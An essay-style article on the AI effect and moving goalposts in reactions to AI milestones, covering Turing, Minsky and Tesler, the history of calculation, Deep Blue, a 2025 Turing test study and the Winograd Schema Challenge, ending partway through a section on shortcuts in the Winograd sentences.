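# The AI effect and moving goalposts in reactions to AI benchmark milestones

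## What the AI effect is and where the idea came from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) treated playing chess, reading printed text and recognising speech as hard problems in their field, but after engineers built machines that could do these things, many people came to regard them as routine computation. A closely related charge is moving the goalposts, which means changing the stated condition a system must meet to be credited with an ability after a system has met it or is about to. Critics of AI usually face this charge for making the condition harder to meet, but companies and enthusiasts also move the goalposts when they make it easier so that an existing system already meets it.

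The AI effect has two parts, which people often treat as one. A task stops counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine has achieved it, while tasks that no machine can yet do still count. Someone who says that chess never needed much intelligence may well be right. If they add that some unsolved task does need it, that claim needs its own argument, because chess looked just as convincing until a machine played it well. Learning that one sign was poor is a reason to trust the remaining signs less, at least where people chose them on the same grounds. If someone applies both parts every time, "intelligence" comes to mean whatever machines can't yet do. No machine could then ever show intelligence, and the statement that machines lack it would be true by definition.

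### What a test score is evidence for

Most arguments of this kind now start from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. A test result is a milestone if people publicly treated it in advance as a sign of intelligence or of major progress. Psychologists, who have tested people for more than a century, distinguish the score from the construct, the ability the test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or common sense. Nobody observes a construct directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about it.

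Suppose a school sets its pupils a hundred multiplications to do in their heads and calls this the Test of Mathematical Talent. The score is good evidence of how quickly and accurately a pupil multiplies, but much weaker evidence of whether the pupil could find a proof, which the name also covers. Construct inflation is naming or publicising a test as if it measured a broader ability than it does. If a pocket calculator then gets every answer right, anyone who believed the name must either credit the calculator with mathematical talent or admit that the name was too broad. Admitting this changes the criterion after a machine has met it. It is still the right thing to do, though it would have been more convincing before the calculator took the test.

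In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) report that scores on human intelligence tests predict how long people live, how healthy they are, and how well they do at work and in their studies. They also describe a bias toward written answers to questions set in advance, which schools already prized when they adopted early intelligence tests. Pothos and Widdows think this preference has profoundly affected how people view and pursue AI. The scores' predictions hold among people, though, and a score that goes along with good work in a person need not mean the same for a chatbot, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of written text.

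### Turing and Minsky on the observer

The idea behind the AI effect is about as old as the electronic computer. In "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the mathematician Alan Turing described intelligence as an "emotional concept". Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, explains the phrase as a technical term for a concept whose application depends partly on the observer's reactions. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the properties of the thing we are judging.

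Proudfoot compares intelligence, on Turing's view, to colour and beauty, which many philosophers treat as response-dependent. An object is red only if it looks red to normal observers in normal conditions, and the object's own properties matter too. Turing was therefore not saying that a thing is intelligent whenever someone thinks it is, although the roboticist Rodney Brooks later wrote that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer".

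If a judgment of intelligence depends that much on the observer, it can change even when the machine doesn't. Turing said something similar about brains in a 1952 discussion. He thought that anyone who could see cause and effect working themselves out in a brain would stop regarding the process as thinking and see it as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work".

Turing's 1948 report also lists people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals as an objection to thinking machines. He called this objection purely emotional, by which, as Proudfoot points out, he meant irrational. He thought such objections needed no refutation, but he carefully considered others, including one based on Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics. So his early writings contain two different explanations for why an observer might refuse to call a machine intelligent: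 the observer has found out how it works, or dislikes the argument's conclusion.

Thirteen years after the report, the MIT mathematician Marvin Minsky (1961) developed the explanation from understanding in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the paper surveys how programs of the day solved problems, such as by searching through possible solutions or breaking a hard problem into easier ones. Near the end, Minsky concedes that he has not found anything he could isolate as intelligence. He does not expect to find it in any one of these methods, even once programmers have combined them into something powerful. He thinks the question of what intelligence "really is" is more about aesthetics or dignity than a technical matter. The word seems to him to cover little more than "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand".

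By that definition, we stop calling a process intelligent once we understand it, even if it performs as well as ever. Minsky compares this to depth in mathematics, where a theorem seems trivial once one really understands the proof, though one may still wonder how anybody discovered it. Programs disappoint in a similar way. Someone who looks for the heart of a program finds high-level routines that only pass control to other routines and, beneath those, senseless loops of trivial operations.

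Minsky took this as a warning against concluding that computers cannot think. He wrote that the same may happen with people when we finally understand how a human being works, and that the feeling of mystery will then weaken, along with some of our self-approval. This is a serious problem for anyone who denies that an ability is intelligent merely because its mechanism is known, since by the same reasoning humans would no longer count as intelligent once brain science succeeded. Someone could still argue that a particular mechanism is of the wrong kind, but they would have to explain what is wrong with it beyond the fact that we know how it works. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made a related observation about how explaining a program affects the people who admire it.

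When Minsky wrote, machines had done little that people could have stopped counting as intelligence. His own examples were proofs of rather undistinguished theorems, programs that occasionally beat their designers at games, and the recognition of hand-printed letters. So his remark reads better as a prediction than as a complaint about how the public had treated his field.

### Tesler's sentence and its misquotation

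Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler made a remark that people usually quote as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made this version known as Tesler's Theorem. Tesler wrote in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The two versions make different claims. The misquotation is about the name of a research field, and read that way it is often fair. The historian Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* of an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's practical successes, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems to show. This can happen without any prejudice about machines. A post office that buys software for reading addresses will probably call it address-reading software, without taking a position on whether reading requires intelligence.

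Tesler's own sentence is about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence they believe is unique to humans, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. He was describing a rule he believed others followed, but when the sentence is quoted on its own, it can look like a definition he was recommending.

In 2002, Brooks observed that people tend to regard a system as just computation once they understand it. Minsky had made the same point, but by 2002 there were decades of working systems to support it. This explanation differs from Tesler's, which is wounded pride. Pride would lead people to demote an ability whether or not anyone had explained how the machine did it. If understanding is the cause, people should still consider a machine intelligent when nobody can explain how it works.

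### How calculation lost its prestige

Tesler's mention of animals implies that the pattern does not depend on machines, and the history of arithmetic supports this. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, Daston (2017) asks how calculation, which schools from Babylon to Prussia had taught alongside reading and writing, almost ceased to count as an intellectual activity. An important episode in her account is a French project that began in 1791. The engineer Gaspard de Prony wanted about 200,000 logarithms, each to at least 14 decimal places. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in pin-making and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians developed the general formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis turned those into simple numerical steps, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did millions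 of additions and subtractions.

These workers used nothing more complicated than a quill pen, but Prony called their methods "purely mechanical". He reported that the workers with the most limited intelligence produced the sheets with the fewest errors. The British mathematician Charles Babbage liked this remark and repeated it often. He concluded that a machine could replace such people, and he designed one, the Difference Engine. Babbage was proposing his machine by 1822, and Prony published his remark about the workers in 1824. The demotion had therefore begun, at least in their minds, about half a century before calculating machines came into widespread use in the 1870s.

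In Daston's account, the arrival of calculating machines further weakened the association between calculation and intelligence, because they made human calculators seem more mechanical rather than seeming intelligent themselves. Observatories, insurance offices and railways increasingly hired women to operate the machines, chiefly because women cost less. The work remained exhausting. A 1931 study of machine operators on the French railways counted sixteen separate steps in each calculation, and in the researchers' view nobody could sustain such attention for long without rest. In a review of a book by the historian Matthew Jones, Daston (2018) reports that Jones reached a similar conclusion about the early calculating machines. Calculation stopped counting as intelligence, and people did not immediately take the machines' ability to calculate as a sign of artificial intelligence.

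A good deal of this looks like snobbery. The tasks lost prestige as the pay and status of the people doing them fell, though the mental effort stayed about the same. But there was also evidence that talent for calculation was narrow. People had long told stories about the childhood arithmetic of Gauss and Ampère as early signs of mathematical genius. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave two calculating prodigies many tests and reviewed what others had written about such people. He concluded that only their memory and attention were prodigious, and only for numbers. He also had one of them compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store, who were used to adding up prices in their heads. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying by small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems with more digits.

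Binet's study of people produced the kind of evidence that the school with its Test of Mathematical Talent would have needed. The evidence is thin, since it rests on two subjects and a collection of older reports. It also wasn't far removed from the debate about machines, because Daston notes that arguments separating calculation from mathematics featured prominently in treatises on calculating machines. Even so, there was a fair case in 1900 that fast arithmetic was a poor sign of mathematical talent, though the railway operators knew it was wrong to say that it took no mental effort.

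### Prejudice or learning

Calculation fits both of the usual readings of the AI effect, one of which treats it as prejudice. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a 2025 Scientific American essay by Deni Ellis Béchard, begins with a friend of the author who believes humanlike AI has already arrived. The friend argues that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike or even superhuman if they had seen them. The essay also cites Hofstadter for the view that we downgrade each skill once machines acquire it, to preserve humanity's distinction.

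The other reading is that people have learned something. Béchard accepts part of this, writing that our grasp of intelligence has grown significantly. Until a machine played excellent chess, only humans had done so, and nobody could tell how much of the rest of the human mind it required. A machine that plays superbly and does nothing else shows that the rest isn't needed. People who say so afterwards are reporting a result that wasn't available earlier.

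The thought experiment about 1995 shows that the criterion has moved since then, which few people would dispute, but it does not show whether the move was justified. Observers in 1995 had met fluent conversation on any subject only in human beings, so they would naturally have inferred from it everything else that accompanies it in people. Some of those inferences might have been mistaken, but a critic today cannot assume that they were without testing them for each system.

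When someone reclassifies an ability, it helps to ask whether they apply the same rule to people. Pothos and Widdows would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over more than a hundred kilometres, because most pigeons have evolved that ability. For the same reason, they would not call an individual person intelligent for learning to walk. One may disagree with this rule, but it was not designed to exclude pigeons. A rule that demotes an ability only in machines needs more justification. So does a reclassification made without any new finding, or one that lowers the value of the tests machines have passed but not of those they have yet to pass.

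Each change of mind may be a correction, a dismissal or a mixture of the two. It is a correction if it rests on evidence that the test did not measure what people said it measured, and a dismissal if it keeps a conclusion about machines without such evidence. The same distinction applies to promoters, who may lower a criterion because they have learned that it required something irrelevant, or only because their system could not meet it.

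The order of the inquiry affects the answer. It should begin with what people claimed before the milestone, because people can only move a criterion they once held, and memories of old criteria are unreliable. It should then ask whether the test measured the ability in its name, and after that whether anything about the machine's method counts against the result. Those facts are needed to judge how far a pass should change one's mind, which will usually be somewhat rather than completely or not at all. Motives can wait until then, even though psychologists have begun to study them experimentally, because a critic with wounded pride or a promoter with shares to sell may still have a sound argument. The last steps are to examine the test that replaced the old one, including whether its designers said in advance what passing it would mean, and to compare the verdicts people gave at the time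 with what happened next.

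## Finding out what was claimed before the milestone

The best evidence of an earlier criterion is a dated statement by a named person, made before anyone knew the result. Even honest people misremember dates. In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, apparently meaning that it could serve the field as the fruit fly had served genetics. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who often repeated the remark, dated it to probably 1966 in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) and to 1965 in *AI as Sport* (1997). Historians also make mistakes. Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011) credits a famous sentence about chess and the human intellect to a 1973 article by Herbert Simon and William Chase, but Simon had already published it in 1958 with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw. A fifteen-year error matters when the aim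 is to establish what people said before machines could play well.

A dated statement may also be a forecast rather than a criterion. In 1996 the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best chess players. After IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, McDermott admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that he had been wrong. His forecast was about when a machine would win, and didn't address what a win would show about the machine.

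### Necessary and sufficient criteria

The wording of a claim matters as much as its date. Suppose someone says that no machine without intelligence could play good chess. That makes good chess a sufficient criterion: once a machine plays well, the speaker has to credit it with intelligence or take the statement back. Now suppose someone says that a machine that can't play good chess isn't intelligent. That makes good chess only a necessary criterion, in the way that an editor has to be able to read. A machine that then plays well has cleared one obstacle, and the speaker can go on denying that it is intelligent without having moved anything. (Applied to people, this criterion would exclude most of us, which is a reason to doubt that many critics meant it.)

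Ordinary speech blurs the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions. Strictly, "Computers won't be intelligent until they can hold a conversation" means only that conversation is necessary for intelligence, but many listeners will hear a promise to call the first fluent computer intelligent. This ambiguity can help a critic, who seems to make a bold claim before the milestone but turns out afterwards to have promised nothing. Sometimes the critic's other writings show which meaning they intended. If nothing does, the charge of moving the goalposts remains unproven, though the critic can still be faulted for being unclear.

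Someone who did commit to a sufficient criterion still has two consistent responses when a machine meets it. The Bell Labs mathematician Claude Shannon described both in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the first article on the subject, written before any such program existed. He observed that people generally thought skilful chess required "thinking". A solution to the programming problem, he wrote, would force us either to admit that mechanised thinking is possible or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". He took no side, but the word "further" suggests that he thought people had narrowed the concept before.

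Narrowing the concept is not cheating in itself, just as it wasn't with the calculator and the Test of Mathematical Talent. But a critic who narrows it can't pretend they never held the old belief, and they need a reason other than reluctance for saying that this machine doesn't think.

### The crowd error

Many accounts of the AI effect attribute it to an unspecified "we." The Scientific American essay says that each time AI passes the bar, we raise it. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) repeated the claim a few days later without naming anyone who had raised the bar. As evidence, the Scientific American essay cites the scant news coverage when a language model passed the Turing test in 2025. But thin coverage could just mean that editors had never thought much of the test. To show that someone moved a criterion, one would need to find a person who said beforehand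 that a result would impress them and then wasn't impressed when it came.

The crowd error is to treat the critics of one year and the critics of another as a single person who changed position. It is easy to make because the people arguing change over time. If ten critics each state a different criterion clearly and never change it, and machines meet one criterion a year, then each year one critic concedes and stops writing sceptical articles while the others keep asking for what they always asked for. To someone who reads only the sceptical articles, the critics will seem to move the goalposts every year to something machines can't yet do.

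Real critics don't divide so neatly, but they do differ from one another. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 New York Times report carried by the Spokesman-Review, collected reactions to the first match between Deep Blue and Kasparov, which Kasparov won after losing the opening game. Simon said he would call what Deep Blue did thinking. The report summarized the reply from John Searle, a philosopher who had long argued against mechanical thought, as "Baloney". Searle thought chess was mathematically trivial because both players can see everything relevant, and said that human intelligence required consciousness. Kasparov and his computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, felt they had sensed the beginnings of intelligence in a machine for the first time. Kasparov went further in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, describing a pawn sacrifice by the computer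 as "a wonderful and extremely human move". Paul Saffo, a technology forecaster, asked what "the new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go, or a tax return that didn't provoke an audit.

Of these people, only Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said that he had stopped regarding chess as a sign of thought. Searle's pocket-calculator comparison did not reflect a change in his views, but a reader who remembered the old prestige of chess could easily conclude from it that philosophers had changed their minds. McDermott noticed a year later that a lot of people were rushing to say that Deep Blue wasn't really intelligent, but we would need their names and earlier writings to know how many of them were saying anything new.

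A group's opinion can change even if every individual in it is consistent. Ensmenger describes a long tradition that treated chess as the summit of human intellect, and he writes that as computers got much better at the game, "increasingly no one much cared". That is a claim about the game's reputation, so it doesn't show that any particular critic changed their criterion. Still, a critic shouldn't be able to answer every old quotation with just "I never said that". It is fair to ask what they did say would count. If they never named anything, they haven't moved a criterion, but they also didn't give anyone a criterion to meet.

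### Chess before and after Deep Blue

In 1958, Newell, Shaw and Simon called chess the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their statement contains two claims, which fared differently. The first, softened by "seem", is that building a successful chess machine is sufficient for reaching that core. The second is that its builders would have learned something central about the human mind.

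Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he was wrong by about thirty years. But he kept the same criterion for machine intelligence. In 1996 he told the Times that a computer thinks to some degree when it is selective, meaning that it knows where to look for an answer, and he credited Deep Blue with recognising and discarding useless moves. Computer chess revealed less about the human mind than had been hoped. Simon admitted that he had not foreseen that brute force, the examination of enormous numbers of positions, would bring computers level with people. He added that people and Deep Blue combine selectivity and brute force in different proportions, which rather understates a very large difference. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess "produced little in terms of fundamental theoretical insights".

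Hofstadter's earlier claim was bolder. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He wrote that programs with that ability would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. He labelled his answer a speculation and warned that his opinions might change. Still, it implies that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, which is specific enough to be proved wrong.

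He admitted that it was wrong, telling the Times, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. He had clearly changed his criterion, and he said so when Deep Blue had won only one game against Kasparov, fifteen months before it won a match.

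Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, lists what Deep Blue lacked in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the 1996 match. It couldn't learn or abstract, and it couldn't answer elementary questions about chess, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. All it could do was produce an extraordinarily good next move. These limits are evidence about the machine, regardless of how anyone feels about chess, and they show that world-class play can exist without general intelligence. Davis concluded that the match had thoroughly disproved the prediction that it could not.

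Hofstadter's next step is harder to defend. According to the Times, his book had grouped chess with music and literature as creative pursuits, and in 1996 he removed chess from the group but kept the other two. He said that music deals with mortality, resignation and joy, and that chess has none of that emotional depth. He did at least state a difference, and music was not a new demand, since it was already in his book. But he had just learned that he was a poor judge of what a machine needs to perform at the highest level, and nothing he told the newspaper suggests that he trusted his judgment about music any less.

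Davis tried to save part of the speculation. He thought Hofstadter had been "profoundly right" in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won the match by stepping back from the game, working out where Deep Blue was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that even if a later program overcame this ability at chess, a reasoner who can abstract would still have immeasurably greater creative powers. Saying this before the 1997 rematch protected him against any charge of moving the goalposts. But it also weakened his evidence, because Kasparov's victory can't count much in favour of a claim that his defeat wouldn't have counted against.

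McCarthy's reaction is the easiest to misread. His review, *AI as Sport*, appeared a month after Deep Blue won the 1997 match, and it sounds resentful. He called the match a major sporting event and compared computer chess to a genetics that had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player, which he took as a measure of how poorly researchers understood intelligence.

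McCarthy's complaint concerned specific techniques. People can't examine every move, so they pick out the promising ones, and early programs did this too. Programmers dropped the practice around 1969 because it sometimes discarded good moves and faster computers could manage without it. (McCarthy added in a footnote that someone had since told him Deep Blue did some of this pruning deep in its search.) An early Soviet program could also reject a move because a similar one had failed in a parallel position, but programmers abandoned that as well. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse them somewhat separately before considering how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. He thought people would play almost as well as before, while programs like Deep Blue could no longer search deeply.

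McCarthy had made clear before 1997 that a brute-force victory was not what he wanted from computer chess. *John McCarthy and computer chess* (mclure, 1981), a message on an early computer network, reports him saying at dinner that he became dissatisfied when programs turned from AI towards brute force. That is second-hand, but his own papers from 1989 confirm it. In the abstract of *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he regretted that chess programming had taken on the character of a sport and a business. A month later, in a draft of *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) judged it plausible that known techniques and faster hardware would beat the world champion within ten years. In the same draft he proposed contests that would reward programs for finding the right answer while examining the fewest positions. He made nearly the same proposal in his 1997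 review, which asked for tournaments with severe limits on computation.

So his criterion didn't move, and he never denied that the results meant something. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, he told philosophers who thought machine intelligence was impossible in principle to consider how steadily chess programs were improving. Writers also quote him on the AI effect. Semafor attributes the line "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more" to him and dates it to the 1970s.

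### The Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), Turing reasoned that people who couldn't tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling the human intelligent and the machine not. On this reasoning, passing is a sufficient criterion for intelligence. Turing meant it to be a very general one, since the interrogator may ask about almost any subject.

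Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran the game with 126 of the university's students and again with 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays participants. Each interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to a person and the other to a machine, and had five minutes before choosing which was the human. They analyzed 1,023 games, which were typically about eight messages long. The machines included OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1, which are large language models, the text-trained programs behind today's chatbots. For comparison, the researchers added OpenAI's older GPT-4o and a version of the 1960s chatbot ELIZA.

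GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each played under two sets of instructions. The plain version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background information. The persona version also told it to behave like a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who writes very short messages and doesn't pretend to know much. The table shows the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human.

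| Machine | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, plain | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They counted a machine as passing if interrogators chose it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Any machine could pass this rule if interrogators simply guessed, so they included ELIZA as a check, and interrogators caught it far more often than chance would predict. With the persona, both models passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the real people it played against. Without the persona, both models passed on Prolific but failed with the students.

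Critics could therefore credit the pass to the prompt rather than the model. Jones and Bergen argue that this distinction doesn't matter, because programmers shape every such system and could permanently train the same behaviour into the model. That seems right if the test is meant to show only whether a machine can behave this way. It is less convincing if the test is meant to show what a model does without coaching, but Turing's criterion, as they describe it, doesn't exclude coaching.

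The main objections from people who were unimpressed by GPT-4.5's Turing test result in 2025 were decades old, so they were not invented to move the goalposts. Jones and Bergen trace the complaint that human judges are too easily fooled, because people see minds in simple systems, to Keith Gunderson in 1964 and to Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford in 1995. Searle objected in 1980 to the idea that running a program could amount to understanding, and Ned Block argued in 1981 that the inner workings matter as well as the behaviour. Other writers thought the test was too hard, because the machine has to deceive while the person only has to be honest. By 2009, one count had reached more than 800 separate claims and counter-arguments.

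That shows the arguments aren't moved goalposts, but some people who use them have still changed their standard. Someone who told audiences for twenty years that no machine would ever pass because passing requires a mind, and who began citing Gunderson the week after a machine passed, has changed position, though the new position may be better. Block, by contrast, could repeat in 2025 what he wrote in 1981 without changing his standard.

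The test can also become harder or easier while its rule stays the same. Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic, but interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Lack of knowledge was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Some people took ELIZA for human because it was rude, which they didn't expect from an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that, now that computers excel at logic and numbers, people may have come to regard social intelligence as the hardest part of being human to imitate. If so, the AI effect influenced the test itself, because interrogators had changed their idea of what gives a machine away and the models had to meet the new standard.

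Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence. Their registered hypotheses were about whether people could tell machines from humans, so they were not retracting an earlier claim.

### Raised, clarified, replaced or lowered

A critic raises a criterion by asking for more of the same ability. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose a perfect first move, so he aimed for a skilful game, perhaps comparable to a good human player's. In 1989 a computer called Deep Thought beat a grandmaster. A critic who had accepted Shannon's standard as a sign of thought, but then said that only a victory over the world champion would count, had raised the criterion.

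Clarifying a criterion means settling something that the original left open. Turing suggested five minutes of questioning, but he didn't say whether the interrogators should be experts or have a reason to try hard. Jones and Bergen propose longer games, expert judges and rewards for accuracy as subjects for later research. A critic who now insists on expert judges may be clarifying the criterion or raising it, and can easily present the second as the first. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the critic had earlier given a reason that implied the new detail. Asking for experts is consistent with a long-standing complaint about gullible judges, but it is a change of position for a critic who was happy with ordinary judges until they chose the machine.

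Replacing a criterion means asking for a different ability, as Saffo did when he proposed Go or a tax return in place of chess. His phrase "arbitrary measure" was candid, because he gave no reason why either would show more than chess had. McCarthy had given a reason for Go in 1989. He argued that searching every legal move in Go was hopeless, so programs would have to divide the board into groups of stones and analyse them separately, which nobody yet knew how to make a computer do well.

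Enthusiasts can lower a criterion by accepting an easier version of the test without saying so. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a simplified game in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. This game is probably easier for the machine than Turing's original three-party game, because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. Anyone who announced, based on that result, that a machine had met Turing's original criterion was lowering that criterion. In three-party games with older language models, interrogators had picked out the machine more than 90% of the time.

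## Checking whether the test measured the ability it was named for

When a machine passes a test and a critic responds that the test never measured reasoning or common sense, the critic is making a factual claim that other people can check.

The first step is to check the questions. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, lets a model repeat an answer instead of working it out. Some questions also have a wrong answer key or incomprehensible wording. The next step is to look for shortcuts, features of a question that give away the answer to a system without the ability. One way to find them is to delete the part of the question that a reasoner would need. If the system still scores above chance, something else must be giving the answer away.

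A tester can then keep the reasoning the same and change surface details such as names, symbols or the order of the options. People need to take the changed version too, because a drop in a machine's score means little if people also find the new version harder. Finally, the tester can check whether systems with high scores also do well at other tasks that require the ability. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that prediction is central to evaluation, since we test a system to learn how it will perform outside the test.

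Test designers could do all of this before publishing, but many don't. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. In more than half, the definition of the ability was contested or missing, and a little under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. So checking often begins only after a machine has passed, when many people already have a stake in the answer.

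### Tests made for people

Raven's Progressive Matrices is a well-known reasoning test made up of grids of shapes, each with one shape missing. The shapes change along the rows and columns according to rules, which the test taker has to work out to choose the missing shape. The test requires no reading, and people who do well on it tend to do well on other reasoning tests. As with other intelligence tests, that link may not hold for a machine.

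In 2023 three researchers at UCLA, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, reported that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had outperformed people on a text version of such puzzles, with digits in place of shapes. Hodel and West (2023) note in *Response* that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell did not accept that these digit matrices were as complex and difficult as Raven's problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved the blank, which was always at the bottom right in the original puzzles. People did as well as before, but the scores of GPT-3 and two later models fell sharply. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to people or models.

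Testers have to try moving the blank when they test a machine. They would have little reason to do so with people, because a person who has worked out the rules can usually fill a blank in any position.

A test can also miss an ability that the test-taker has. Burden imagines giving a dog an intelligence test that works well for people. The dog scores zero, partly because it can't read, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Burden calls this a failure of external validity, meaning that the test's conclusions hold in one setting or group but not in another.

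Human tests also leave out many abilities that every adult has, because a question that everyone answers correctly can't help rank them. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution, which has refined seeing and moving over hundreds of millions of years but has had very little time to refine abstract thought. The older skills feel effortless to us because they are so highly developed. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has objected that the paradox describes what AI researchers choose to work on and doesn't predict which problems will be hard. Even if he is right, a machine's high score on a human intelligence test is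 no evidence about the abilities the test leaves out.

Anyone who took Moravec seriously would test machines on something that nearly everybody does without noticing.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of that kind as an alternative to the Turing test. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the example that its questions follow. The best-known question uses the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers have to say what is too large, and they answer that it is the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", they say the suitcase is too small.

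A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, identical except for a word or two that change what the pronoun refers to. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Levesque argued that any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, points to the same answer in both sentences and so is right only half the time. His rules also excluded pairs that a machine could solve by associating words. For example, they ruled out a sentence about a racecar that zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Without such clues, he thought, a machine would need to know something about the world. In the trophy example, it would need to know that a thing won't fit in a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small.

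Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped develop the test, also co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). The paper reports that Davis had written most of the test's questions and could write about three an hour. Many promising sentences failed because English conventions for pronouns can override common sense. The standard set ended up with only 273 sentences.

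The designers had also received warnings. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had earlier been wrong about chess, wrote to Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding unsolved. Two months later Ed Hovy, another researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on this test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. All three raised these concerns years before any machine did well on the test, so they were not moving the goalposts.

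At the only competition, in 2016, six systems attempted 60 similar pronoun questions, and the best answered 58% correctly. Researchers then began using large language models. The table gives scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected for the standard set, where guessing scores 50%. BERT and RoBERTa are language models from Google and Facebook, respectively.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
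| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Early language models | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with training on similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the BERT system in the table.

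### The shortcuts in the Winograd sentences

In 2018 Trichelair and colleagues found that simple word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, despite Levesque's rule. In one of these, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. Word association picks out the roof because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees.

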